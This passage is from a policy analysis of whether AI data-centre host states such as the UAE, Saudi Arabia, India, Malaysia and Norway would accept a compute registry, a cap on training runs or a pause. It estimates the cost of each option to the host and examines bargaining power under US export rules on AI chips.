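Qatar followed the UAE into Pax Silica and signed both of this year's statements, but it was absent from Bletchley and Paris. It too has no known position on a cap or pause.

Multilateral forums add little evidence of where any of these countries stand. The UAE received an invitation in 2024 to join the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, according to an editorial in The National. That process began in the G7, and its code of conduct for developers is voluntary. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 without a vote, so every host accepted it, but the dialogue produces only a summary by its chairs, not binding decisions.

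The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, is newer and deals directly with frontier models. Its signatories agree that no state or company can manage the risks alone. A week later, an editorial in The National listed the UAE's recent commitments. The list included a declaration on protecting children, made in Paris the same week as the AI safety declaration, but not the AI safety declaration itself, which is weak evidence that the UAE did not sign it.

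### European hosts

Only the European hosts have legal duties that resemble a registry. Sweden and Finland are in the EU, so the AI Act's requirement that developers report models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP already applies there, and Norway has been preparing to adopt the Act through its agreement with the EU. But the requirement covers only developers that offer models on the European market, wherever they train them, so it would not apply to a company that trained a model near Narvik and sold it only in Asia.

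Norway also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. States that ratify it must assess the need for a "moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Host governments have rarely signed treaties that mention a moratorium, but this clause covers uses of AI systems, not their training, and each state makes its own assessment.

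On 2 December 2026 the leaders of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a declaration with eight companies on closing the gap with the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, according to Curs de Guvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Sweden had joined Pax Silica on its own before the EU did (InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026)). News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Helberg expected Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration in the week after the ceremony, but there has been no public confirmation that they did.

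| Host | Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | San Francisco, November 2026 | Public position on a cap or pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expects no slowdown; silent on joining |
| Saudi Arabia | Both | No | Apparently not | No | None known |
| India | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Malaysia | Neither | No | Unclear | No | None known |
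| Qatar | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Norway | Neither | Yes | Probably | No | None known |

### Which acts cost something

A government can sign any of these statements without changing anything, so its signature is poor evidence of whether it would accept a limit. Giving up money, suppliers or control is better evidence, and most of the known examples come from the UAE, through G42.

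In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a board seat, after G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. The deal included a binding agreement involving the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). By dropping Huawei, G42 gave up much of its fallback if Washington refused to sell to it. In return it received capital and a better chance of buying the best chips. The break with Huawei shows that Abu Dhabi will accept lasting limits on which suppliers it can use if the reward is large enough.

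G42's monitoring system is closer to what a training agreement would need. In February 2026 the company announced its "intent to develop and implement" a framework for securing American chips, as The National (2026) reported. G42 promises "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system is still a pilot, but it tracks every workload and every token (the small pieces of text that models read and write), according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Helberg told a congressional hearing that it would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's UAE clusters in breach of export rules.

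If the system works as the embassy describes, it could probably distinguish a month-long training run from ordinary inference, which would provide much of what a registry needs. But there is no independent account of the pilot. It covers clusters that G42 owns, so chips that Oracle or another American company brought to Stargate UAE might fall outside it. The UAE offered this access to reassure Washington that Chinese companies were not using the chips. It would be much harder to get the UAE to accept an international inspectorate that included Chinese officials.

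Washington's reward, a licence exemption for G42, lasts only until about April 2027. Bloomberg has reported that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep the access it provides. G42 declined to comment and has made no final decision. A sale would be the biggest concession so far, since it would give foreigners control of a company that the president's brother chairs.

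Each of these steps dealt with who could supply G42, use its chips or monitor their use. None reduced the amount of computing power in the UAE, and G42 took them to get more. They are fairly good evidence that the UAE would accept a registry if Washington ran it or trusted whoever did. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept a cap, and a pause would take away part of what the UAE made these concessions to get. The nearest Emirati precedent for giving up a capability is the UAE's 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium.

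## What would a registry, a cap or a pause cost a host state?

A registry would cost a host country almost no rent. A cap on the largest training runs would probably cost it less than $2 billion a year for each gigawatt of AI computing, and perhaps nothing, because owners could use the freed machines for inference. A pause could cost several times as much. No government has faced any of these choices, so the figures come from a simple model that uses market prices and company accounts. The Gulf governments also want more than money from their clusters.

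### The participation condition

A government will normally join an agreement only if it expects to be at least as well off inside as outside. For a limit on training, the condition is

F ≤ T + P + D

where each term is an amount of money per year. F is the income that the limit takes away from the host. T is the value of benefits reserved for members, such as easier access to chips. P is the value of the penalties the host avoids by joining, of which the most serious would be losing its chip supply. D is the value the host puts on the risk that its own joining removes.

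D includes only the extra safety that the UAE's own signature brings, so it is much smaller than the value of a safer world. If the United States and China restrain their developers, the UAE is safer whether or not it signs. Suppose a government counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of $5 trillion, roughly what all the Gulf sovereign funds manage (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). If its joining cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, D would be $0.5 billion a year. Nobody knows the true reduction, but a government that expects the race to carry on regardless, as Al Bannai does, would put it close to zero.

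F is the product of three numbers:

F = R × h × u

R is the site's yearly rental income, h is the share of that income the host keeps, and u is the share of the site's use that the limit bars. For a 1 GW site with R at $10 billion and h and u both at 0.3, F is the product of the three, or $0.9 billion a year. The host should join if T, P and D total at least that much. These inputs are round numbers, but evidence exists for better estimates.

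### Rent, the host's share and the barred share

Three estimates of R are fairly close. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt of current Nvidia chips rents for about $12 billion a year, assuming $3 per chip-hour, and that Microsoft charges OpenAI about $14 billion. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is for $300 billion over five years and covers 4.5 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt a year (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI signs contract to buy $300 billion worth of Oracle computing power*). The calculations below use $13 billion.

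The host's share, h, depends on who owns the equipment and when the government decides. At Stargate UAE, most of the rent would probably go to G42, as the likely owner of the chips. But G42 has to buy the hardware first. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW site in the United States costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, including a normal return on capital. If costs in Abu Dhabi are similar, that leaves $4.5 billion of the $13 billion, so h is about 0.35.

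That figure applies to a government that has not yet ordered the chips. Once it has paid for them, idling them saves mainly electricity, about $0.6 billion a year at the prices and usage Epoch assumes. The host then loses nearly all the rent on every barred hour, and h rises to about 0.95. A limit agreed before the big chip deliveries would therefore cost the UAE much less than the same limit two years later.

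The barred share, u, depends on which computing the limit covers. In the first half of 2026, at least 66 per cent of the computing that Anthropic paid for went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Only a small part of research spending pays for the big final runs that a cap would catch. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of final runs at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent for MiniMax, also Chinese. If Anthropic's share is in that range, final runs take between 6 and 15 per cent of its computing.

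The training times worked out earlier lead to a similar result. A site using a full gigawatt would need 8 to 41 days for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban that prevented one such run a year would affect 2 to 11 per cent of the site's time.

The value of u at any one site can differ from a developer's average. It would be far higher in Abu Dhabi if OpenAI reserved that site for training, but public descriptions of Stargate UAE emphasize inference. It would be lower at an ordinary site because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

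| Limit on a 1 GW site renting for $13 billion a year | Share of use barred (u) | Yearly loss, decided before buying chips (h = 0.35) | Yearly loss, decided after buying chips (h = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Cap that stops only the largest final runs | 0.06 to 0.15 | $0.3–0.7 billion | $0.7–1.9 billion |
| Pause on all training and research | Up to 0.66 | Up to $3.0 billion | Up to $8.2 billion |

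All of these losses assume that the barred machines stand idle.

### A registry

A registry doesn't prohibit any use of the chips, so the host keeps its rental income as long as customers don't mind the reporting. If a tenth of them left for a country without a registry, a host that had already bought its chips would lose about $1.2 billion a year, as much as under a cap. A registry could also attract customers. Zalayat (2026) notes in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* that weak privacy rules and the closeness of AI firms to the security services may deter Western companies from keeping sensitive models in the Gulf, and outside checks might reassure some of those companies.

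Secrecy is likely to be the more serious objection. Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both AI and intelligence in the UAE, and Zalayat recalls that a popular Emirati messaging app turned out to be a government spying tool. Inspectors who examined logs in a G42 data hall might see work unrelated to frontier training. A registry could exempt government clusters, but any member could then exploit the exemption.

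A government at risk of attack may also be reluctant to hand over a list of its data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because of its role in American intelligence, according to EnterpriseAM. The largest sites are visible from space anyway, so a confidential register would add little to what an enemy already knows. Details of which customer runs what in which building would be more sensitive.

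### A cap

The table overstates the losses from a cap if owners can rent the freed machines to someone else, as they probably could at present. Anthropic says in its filing that its customers want more computing than it can supply. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers who paid $16.3 billion, so its prices could fall by about 85 per cent before they no longer covered the cost of serving customers. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate an even wider gap, with more than $100 billion of revenue a year from a gigawatt that rents for $12 billion, though their estimate comes from a simulation that their firm sells. While the shortage lasts, a cap on final runs might cost a host almost nothing.

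The shortage may not last. If supply catches up with demand, operators will have to compete for customers to use the machines that a cap frees, and the loss will move towards the figures in the table.

An agreement could also raise the price of computing capacity for banned training in countries that stay out. Ontiveros and colleagues report that developers will pay up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt for large capacity that is ready within months. If a non-party could charge that much for training banned elsewhere, and sold 15 per cent of its computing time for it, joining would cost the country about $7 billion a year instead of $1.9 billion. It would need customers whose own governments were also outside the agreement or were not enforcing it. American and Chinese developers would not qualify if both governments had signed the agreement and enforced it, and few others could afford the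 price.

### A pause

For a pause, a u of 0.66 is an upper limit because it includes small experiments and Anthropic's own use of its models, most of which a pause on training above some level would not affect. Inference could fill some of the gap but probably not all. If Anthropic moved all its research computing to customers, its serving capacity would more than triple at once. Its unmet demand may not be that large, and might shrink as customers waited for better models that did not come.

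An $8.2 billion loss would hurt even the UAE. Before the war with Iran, the International Monetary Fund forecast Emirati budget surpluses of $158 billion over five years, according to Alexander, or about $32 billion a year. A year-long pause on a single gigawatt could cost up to about a quarter of one year's surplus, and a cap could cost at most 6 per cent.

Worldwide limits would also lower the rent, since machines everywhere would become available at the same time. A 20 per cent fall would cost a 1 GW site $2.6 billion a year, more than the cap's direct cost. F should exclude this loss because the host would bear it whether or not it joined. The loss gives a host good reason to argue against a pause during negotiations, but it is no reason to stay out once other countries have agreed.

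### Chips, power plants and loans

Gulf governments have long experience of cutting oil production, but a pause would destroy income, not just delay it. Oil left in the ground can still be sold later, while a chip left idle for a year loses a year of its short working life and is worth less once newer models are on sale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a gigawatt of server power at about $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. At the yearly rate Epoch uses to spread the cost of servers, that hardware costs about $7 billion a year, or $0.6 billion a month. This should not be added to the lost rent, which would have paid for the chips. If a worldwide pause also slowed the sale of newer chips, the old ones would keep more of their value.

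The buildings and power lines, which account for the other $14 billion, last longer and cost about $1.8 billion a year at Epoch's rate for facilities. The power plants are the easiest to repurpose. The large solar and battery project that Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewables company, is building for data centres was originally meant to make green hydrogen for export, according to Alexander. A plant like this can probably be switched to another customer again, at least where the grid is short of power.

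Borrowers would still have to repay their loans during a pause. Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, has borrowed $2.62 billion for up to ten years from Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and First Abu Dhabi Bank, according to MEED's *Khazna secures $2.62bn for UAE data centre projects*. Both lenders are local, so if Khazna could not pay, the loss would stay in the country. Some companies also borrow against the chips themselves. The American cloud company CoreWeave had $2.3 billion of such debt in 2023 and a $7.5 billion facility in 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *Data centres and AI compute infrastructure insights 2026* (2026). Chips are poor security in a pause because they lose value while the borrower earns nothing from them.

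Who loses first in a pause depends on the rental contract. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, explain that Anthropic must pay for some of its computing contracts whether it uses the machines or not, including a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036. It can cancel its lease with SpaceX from 2027 on 90 days' notice. The developer would bear most of the loss from a pause under a contract like Amazon's, while the owner of the chips would bear all of it after three months under one like SpaceX's. OpenAI's contract in Abu Dhabi is private. Even a strict contract may excuse the tenant if a government order makes the work illegal, and a host that signed a pause would have to issue that order itself.

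### Motives other than rent

Cheap power is a weaker reason for developers to choose a host state than it seems. At American prices, electricity makes up only about 7 per cent of the yearly cost of a 1 GW site, so halving the price would save a developer about $0.3 billion a year on a bill of $8.5 billion. Developers come to the Gulf more because its governments can provide land, electricity and capital quickly. Most of what those governments want in return isn't counted in R.

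The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said that the kingdom would export data instead of oil. Oil income lets the Gulf monarchies give citizens public jobs and subsidies without taxing them, and Zalayat describes AI as their plan for keeping this arrangement when that income shrinks. A single site brings in far too little for that. At $4.5 billion per gigawatt a year after costs, even five gigawatts would earn the UAE only about $23 billion a year. A government that sees those five gigawatts as the start of an industry will judge a cap by its effect on the whole industry, and a loss of $0.7 billion a year is a poor measure of that effect.

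The second motive Zalayat identifies is protection. In 2019 the United States did not respond to an Iranian attack on Saudi oil facilities, and Gulf rulers concluded that their oil no longer guaranteed American help. They hope that Washington will defend data centres on which American companies depend. The data centres would keep this protective value under a cap, because American customers would still use them for inference every day. A pause that left them idle would weaken it. The March strikes raise a separate doubt about whether data centres bring protection, because large American-run sites attracted attacks.

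Prestige is the hardest motive to quantify. In *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) describes governments that want a prime place in the next world order and expect selling both oil and computing to give them more influence over their partners. Such a government might more readily accept a cap that applied equally to Washington and Beijing than one that appeared to restrict only latecomers.

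Domestic politics in the Gulf adds little pressure to accept limits. Alexander finds no public opposition to data centres there, where consumers pay subsidised electricity prices and protest is rare. In the United States, by contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. Fear of unemployment is also weaker in the Gulf. Migrants' share of private-sector jobs ranges from 78 per cent in Oman to 99 per cent in Qatar, and governments can send them home, so migrants would bear most of the job losses that AI might cause. Clerical jobs in government, which many citizens hold, are an exception.

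All these motives would weaken if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. The Gulf could then have half-empty data centres, and a government with idle chips would give up little by signing a cap. Zalayat cites NEOM, the Saudi mega-city whose plans the kingdom has already cut back, as an example of where overambition can lead.

### Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf sovereign funds own parts of the American companies whose training a limit would restrict. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, bought $500 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024 at about a tenth of their early 2026 price. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, invested in OpenAI in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and OpenAI has since raised money at $830 billion. Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi bought into xAI at a valuation of $50 billion, a fifth of what SpaceX later paid for the company. Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion for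 1.2 per cent of xAI weeks before that sale. Alexander estimates that Gulf investors' holdings in the major AI companies are worth tens of billions of dollars.

The exact stakes are mostly secret. EnterpriseAM reports that Anthropic's filing shows only that no Gulf investor owns the 5 per cent that would require disclosure, and that existing investors expect the company to list at a valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion. At that valuation, 1 per cent is worth at least $15 billion. If a limit cut the share price by a fifth, a fund with 1 per cent would lose $3 billion at once, more than a cap on a 1 GW site would cost in a year.

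There is a good case that a limit would hurt Anthropic's shareholders, including Gulf governments. Investors are paying for growth that depends on better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems develop their successors and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A cap would slow that plan, and a pause would stop it. The company has also signed contracts for about $800 billion of computing. If it had to pay for much of that without training anything new, its shareholders would suffer, and Gulf governments that own shares would have a reason to oppose the limit.

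Other investors could reasonably welcome a cap. Research is the main source of Anthropic's operating losses, while serving customers is very profitable. If all its rivals slowed down too, a company could spend less on research and keep more of its revenue, and new competitors could not overtake it by building a bigger cluster. This argument is stronger for the Gulf funds than for the companies. Abu Dhabi holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it gains little when one takes customers from another, but it would gain if all three spent less to keep up with each other.

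A cap may not protect the leaders, because it stops them first while companies behind them can keep improving until they reach the same limit. Denain and Wu point out that followers can learn what works from the frontier and skip much of the experimenting. Their evidence for this is thin, since MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai doesn't. If followers catch up, several companies will sell similar models and prices will fall. The funds could therefore gain or lose under a cap. They would more likely lose under a long pause, because the value of these companies depends heavily on future models.

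Either way, the shares affect a host's lobbying more than its decision to sign. American law would bind OpenAI whether or not the UAE joined, so the shares would rise or fall by about the same amount in both cases. They belong in F only if the host's signature changes their price, for example by closing a loophole the companies would otherwise use.

### Renting out space or building models

A host that only rents out space has little to lose. Malaysia is the clearest case, because the chips usually belong to DayOne's tenants and the rent on them leaves the country. If Malaysia's share, h, were as large as the 473 MW site's whole electricity bill, it would be about 0.05. A cap that barred 6 to 15 per cent of use there would then cost Malaysia about $20 million to $50 million a year, even if the barred capacity stood idle. Malaysia would also lose some taxes and wages, but a modest package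 of benefits could cover all these losses. Its government might worry more about tenants moving to a neighbour that had not signed, which is a reason to ask the region's hosts to join together.

A government that wants its own frontier models faces a loss that rent does not measure. G42 pays no rent to another company when it trains a model on its own chips, but the model may be what Abu Dhabi values most. The UAE's economy minister, Abdulla bin Touq Al Marri, called AI "a sovereignty for every single nation" and compared it to spending on defence. Soliman reports that the Gulf states want to develop AI as well as invest in it and buy it. They have begun with models for languages that the big companies neglect, such as Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Qatar's Fanar, both for Arabic, and G42's NANDA, for Hindi.

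A cap might not affect such models for years, though it would restrict later ones. If the cap were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Biden administration's reporting threshold, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 last year would reach it after about five weeks of training one model. Few national laboratories would commit so much of their hardware to a single run.

For an ambitious latecomer, the level of a cap and how it changes over time matter more than whether one exists. A high, fixed cap would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while Abu Dhabi's engineers caught up, helped by better methods that get more from the same FLOP. Latecomers would still lack the leaders' data and staff, and could no longer make up for that with a bigger cluster. Lowering the cap every year to offset better methods would close the gap in FLOP, but it would also stop a latecomer from ever reaching today's frontier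 through its own training runs.

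## Who has the stronger hand once a cluster is built, the host or the chip supplier?

The United States currently has the stronger hand over its Gulf partners because it controls who may buy the chips through its export rules, and their plans depend on chips it has not yet released. It has much less control over chips already installed, which a host would use if it wanted to train above a cap. Two theories of bargaining help explain this difference, although they lead to opposite conclusions.

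### The obsolescing bargain and weaponized interdependence

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", using oil and minerals as his main examples. Before a mine exists, the foreign company can go elsewhere and nobody knows whether the ore is worth digging, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has spent its money and found ore, it cannot move the mine, and the risk that justified those terms has gone. Local officials have also learnt how the business works. The government then demands a larger share, and the company usually accepts because a smaller profit is better than none. The Gulf states did much the same with their oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought Aramco between 1973 and 1980 from the American firms that had built it.

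The pattern is weaker outside raw materials. Stephen Kobrin tested it in 1987 on several hundred American-owned factories in developing countries and found that power did not inherently shift to the host. A factory that relies on its parent company for new technology loses value when the parent stops supplying it. An AI cluster is more like such a factory than a mine.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states gain power from networks. New members of a network tend to connect where most others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment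 messages between banks. American officials searched its records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, as one would expect from Vernon's theory. But Britain and the big Western oil companies controlled the tankers and the buyers, so Iran could not sell the oil, and its output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. A Gulf government that took over an American-run cluster would likewise have to consider what the machines were worth without their suppliers.

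### Whose money is stuck

In Vernon's account, the host gains power because foreign investors can't easily withdraw money they have already put into a project. In the Gulf, much of that money belongs to the host. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, Nvidia gets paid around the time of delivery, and G42 is left with about $30 billion of hardware for the full gigawatt, which loses value every month. The data-centre loans and the new power plants are Emirati too. The UAE would therefore lose more from a dispute after construction than before, which favours the supplier. Saudi Arabia is in the same position with Humain.

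Vernon's account fits India better. Once Google has spent the roughly $15 billion it plans to invest at Visakhapatnam, the Indian government could raise taxes or electricity prices and Google would find it hard to leave. Malaysia is somewhere in between. Tenants there could ship out the servers they own, but the government could refuse the re-export permit.

### The July rule

Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but American export law applies to the chips because the factories use American tools and software. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, sorts countries into groups that largely determine what their buyers can get without a licence.

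*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July. It removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles or chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which is mostly close American allies. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now buy a range of military and industrial goods without individual licences.

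BIS was more careful with AI chips. It doesn't normally enforce its licence requirement for advanced chips going to A:5 countries, but it kept the requirement for the UAE and published a list of exempt buyers. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies are also exempt, and neither exemption has an end date. G42 and Core42 are exempt only until 6 April 2027. Every other buyer, including other state-owned Emirati companies, needs a licence or a place on the list.

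To stay exempt after April, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define, or apply again. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that becoming one could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring. The Commerce Secretary decides on applications within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

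The UAE had bargaining power. BIS justified the change partly by Emirati help in the war with Iran and by Emirati investment in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. But the UAE won these terms before most of its chips had arrived, and G42's supply now depends on how it behaves over the following nine months. BIS could also withdraw the exemptions as quickly as it granted them, because American export law does not require advance notice or public comment. Saudi Arabia has less protection. It holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park told EnterpriseAM that it "may be ephemeral".

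One gap in the rules favours the host. The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date, so an Emirati ministry could keep buying chips after G42 lost its own exemption. The ministry could not lawfully pass them to G42, because the agencies' exemption excludes state-owned companies and contractors, but it could build its own cluster.

### The November rule

The July rule governs who may buy chips, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, also restricts how buyers use them. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

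The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, 750 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, roughly 0.2 per cent of the power at Malaysia's DayOne Nusajaya. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among connected sites, because BIS adds the sites together.

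The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts selling that much computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get American permission for the change, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

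Farrell and Newman's two effects are both present here. Exporters must find out how the operator of a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the operator will not disclose this, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American officials can thus learn who rents computing in buildings they do not control. BIS also says that a country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status, and that its companies may lose access to American goods.

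Malaysia may already be responding to this pressure. The rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies that meet reporting conditions. The Vanguard USA reported that, days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. That would create a simple national registry, though Malaysia has said almost nothing about limits on training.

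The same method could be used to limit training. Instead of covering computing for Chinese companies, the rule could cover any training run above a set number of FLOP, and it would apply to the chips whether or not the host had signed an agreement. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so the officials who might negotiate a limit already know this tool.

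The legal basis of the BIS rule on remote access is open to doubt. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not subject to export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed that bill in January, but it has stalled in the Senate. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. These doubts probably matter less abroad than in an American court, because a data centre in Johor that ignored the rule could be refused its next order of chips even if it won the legal argument.

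### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November Trump said that American companies could still build data centres abroad, but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on those that did. He named a proposed site in Finland that he would block (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*), and said he had not yet told his officials. He gave no details of enforcement (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*), and it is unclear whether existing sites would be affected.

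Only Congress can impose taxes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), which cites Tom's Hardware. No bill or executive order seems to have followed by early December. The administration could get much of the same effect without a tax by removing the eight American companies from the July list or refusing them licences elsewhere, which would reverse a policy less than six months old.

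The threat of losing American tenants gives Washington some power over hosts, since the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus need them. But carrying out the threat could make a forbidden frontier run there more likely. OpenAI and Oracle run Stargate UAE, and their presence is the main reason such a run is unlikely. If they left, Abu Dhabi would still have the building, the electricity and any chips that G42 owned, and it would need new customers.

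American companies also have reasons to resist. The number of local moratoriums on data centres in the United States has passed 500, according to Tom's Hardware, and the harder it is to build at home, the more the companies need hosts. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a lopsided dependence in which the United States needs Gulf energy and capital to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf needs American technology. A bill to speed up energy permits, which the Senate passed the day before Trump spoke, would reduce American dependence on the Gulf if it became law.

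### Running a cluster without its makers

If a government took over Stargate UAE, the chips would still work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch. Even without the operators' passwords, engineers with physical access could probably wipe the servers and install their own software within weeks. They would not get OpenAI's models if the operator had deleted or encrypted them in time. Nvidia's existing software and the free programs that many laboratories use for training would keep working, although unpatched security flaws would accumulate.

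Failures would wear the cluster down slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory over 54 days on about 16,000 chips. That would mean losing about 9 per cent of the chips a year if every fault were permanent, but some were not. At that rate, a site with no spare parts would still have about three quarters of its chips after three years. Nvidia's newer racks may do worse because 72 chips share cooling and switches, so one fault can stop them all.

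Russia's airliners are a useful comparison because they show that machines can keep working for some time after losing their foreign maker's support. After the sanctions of 2022, Russian airlines kept more than 400 planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies. They stripped some planes for parts, bought other parts through third countries, and kept most of the fleet flying for years.

Losing engineers would hurt the host sooner. A long training run needs people who can find out within hours why thousands of chips have stopped. G42 has some, but many of the specialists on site would be American employees, who could go home.

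### What a host could threaten

Seizure is the host's most drastic threat, but a similar move recently went badly for the Dutch government. In September 2025 it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan within days, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. They controlled the head office, but the business depended on a production step that China controlled. The UAE would be in a weaker position than the Dutch because it would need new American chips every year. It would also lose the rent, about $2.6 billion a year for the first 200 megawatts at the price used earlier.

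Cutting off electricity or access is easier to reverse. It would hurt OpenAI, but even if the world's stock of AI chips only doubled in 2026, the first phase would hold less than 1 per cent of it. On the same assumption, the full gigawatt would hold about 3 per cent in early 2028. Each week without power would cost the chips' owner about $50 million in lost rent. A short interruption would work as a warning, but a long one would probably harm the UAE more than OpenAI.

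The Gulf funds could also threaten to withdraw their money. Shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly, so refusing to join the next funding round is the more practical threat, and it may influence companies that need so much capital. In an open conflict, though, an American president could freeze Emirati assets in the United States, much as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022. Those assets include a New York site that Core42 is expanding from 18 to 60 megawatts and space it has leased in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM.

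An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. If it did, that influence depends on who is in office, and Democrats did well in the November midterm elections.

A host could also rent computing to developers that an agreement leaves out. The November rule blocks large rentals to Chinese companies, including those in which a customer from elsewhere trains a model for a Chinese company. It doesn't stop a host from renting to a European or Indian developer for the developer's own use. G42 could sign such a contract for chips it owns without asking OpenAI, and American law doesn't cap the size of the training run. This is the host's strongest source of leverage, though few such developers could pay for a frontier run.

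### Chinese chips

CSIS calls China a viable alternative supplier for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China's chips are less advanced, but it controls their export less tightly and leads in AI models that anyone can download. Saudi Arabia could switch more easily than the UAE, because Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, while the Emirati company G42 gave up its Huawei equipment.

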